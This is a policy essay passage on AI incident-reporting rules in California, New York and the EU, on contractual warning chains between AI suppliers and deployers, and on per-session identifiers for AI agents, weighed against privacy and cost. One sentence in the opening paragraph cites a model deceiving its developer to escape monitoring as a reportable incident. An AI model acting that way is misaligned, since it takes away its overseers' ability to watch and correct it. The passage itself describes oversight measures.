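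California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include injuries caused by loss of control of a model and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

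The false tip in Philadelphia would probably not have met the EU or the Californian definition, because it hurt nobody and the police never acted on it. The deadlines would not have helped much anyway, because they run from when the company learns of an incident, so a company that takes 70 days to notice can still report on time. Counting from the incident would be unfair when the fault is hard to detect, but regulators could at least ask for both dates and publish the typical gap between them.

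These reports also go to governments, but deployers are the ones that need to act. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, come closest to requiring a chain of warnings. If such a system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires its provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. Article 26 requires deployers to tell the provider about serious incidents. Both articles were to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

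A deployer that wants a warning sooner needs to require it in its contract with the supplier. The contract should also require the supplier to pass on warnings from its own suppliers, since otherwise the deployer may hear only about faults the supplier discovered itself.

### Identifiers for AI systems and agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. People who deal with the instance could use the identifier to look up information about it, much as an investigator can look up a particular aircraft and others of the same type. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where a system could have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

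A company running an agent that fills in web forms could give each session a number and add a digital signature, so that nobody else could easily forge it. The website would store the number with the form. If something went wrong, the website's owner would send the number to the company, which would look up the model version, the instructions and the full record of the session. If the Philadelphia tip had carried such a number, the police would have had someone to contact on 18 July, though they would still have had to notice the tip among the spam.

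Identifiers could help with embedded models too. If the provider attached one to every answer, the insurer could store it with each claim. The insurer could then give the provider a list of bad answers without first asking its supplier which model was involved. This works only if every company in the chain passes the identifier on.

The main objection is privacy. If an agent had one permanent identifier, websites could combine their records and follow its user from a clinic to a bank to a lawyer. Using a new number for each session would prevent most of this, and the company could keep secret which user each number belonged to unless there was an incident. But the company would then hold a detailed record that a hacker might steal or a government might demand. An identifier for the model version alone would reveal much less. It would be enough to find other uses of a faulty version, but not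 to reconstruct what one agent did.

Storage is unlikely to be the main cost. A company that kept a one-kilobyte record for each of a million daily sessions would add about a gigabyte a day. Checking who is entitled to see a record and answering enquiries would cost more, and a small deployer might have no staff to do this. Limiting identifiers to agents that can spend money, submit forms or contact strangers would cost less and keep most of the benefit for investigators.

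Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave out the identifier. A website could refuse agents without one, but an agent that fills in a form through an ordinary browser can look much like a person.
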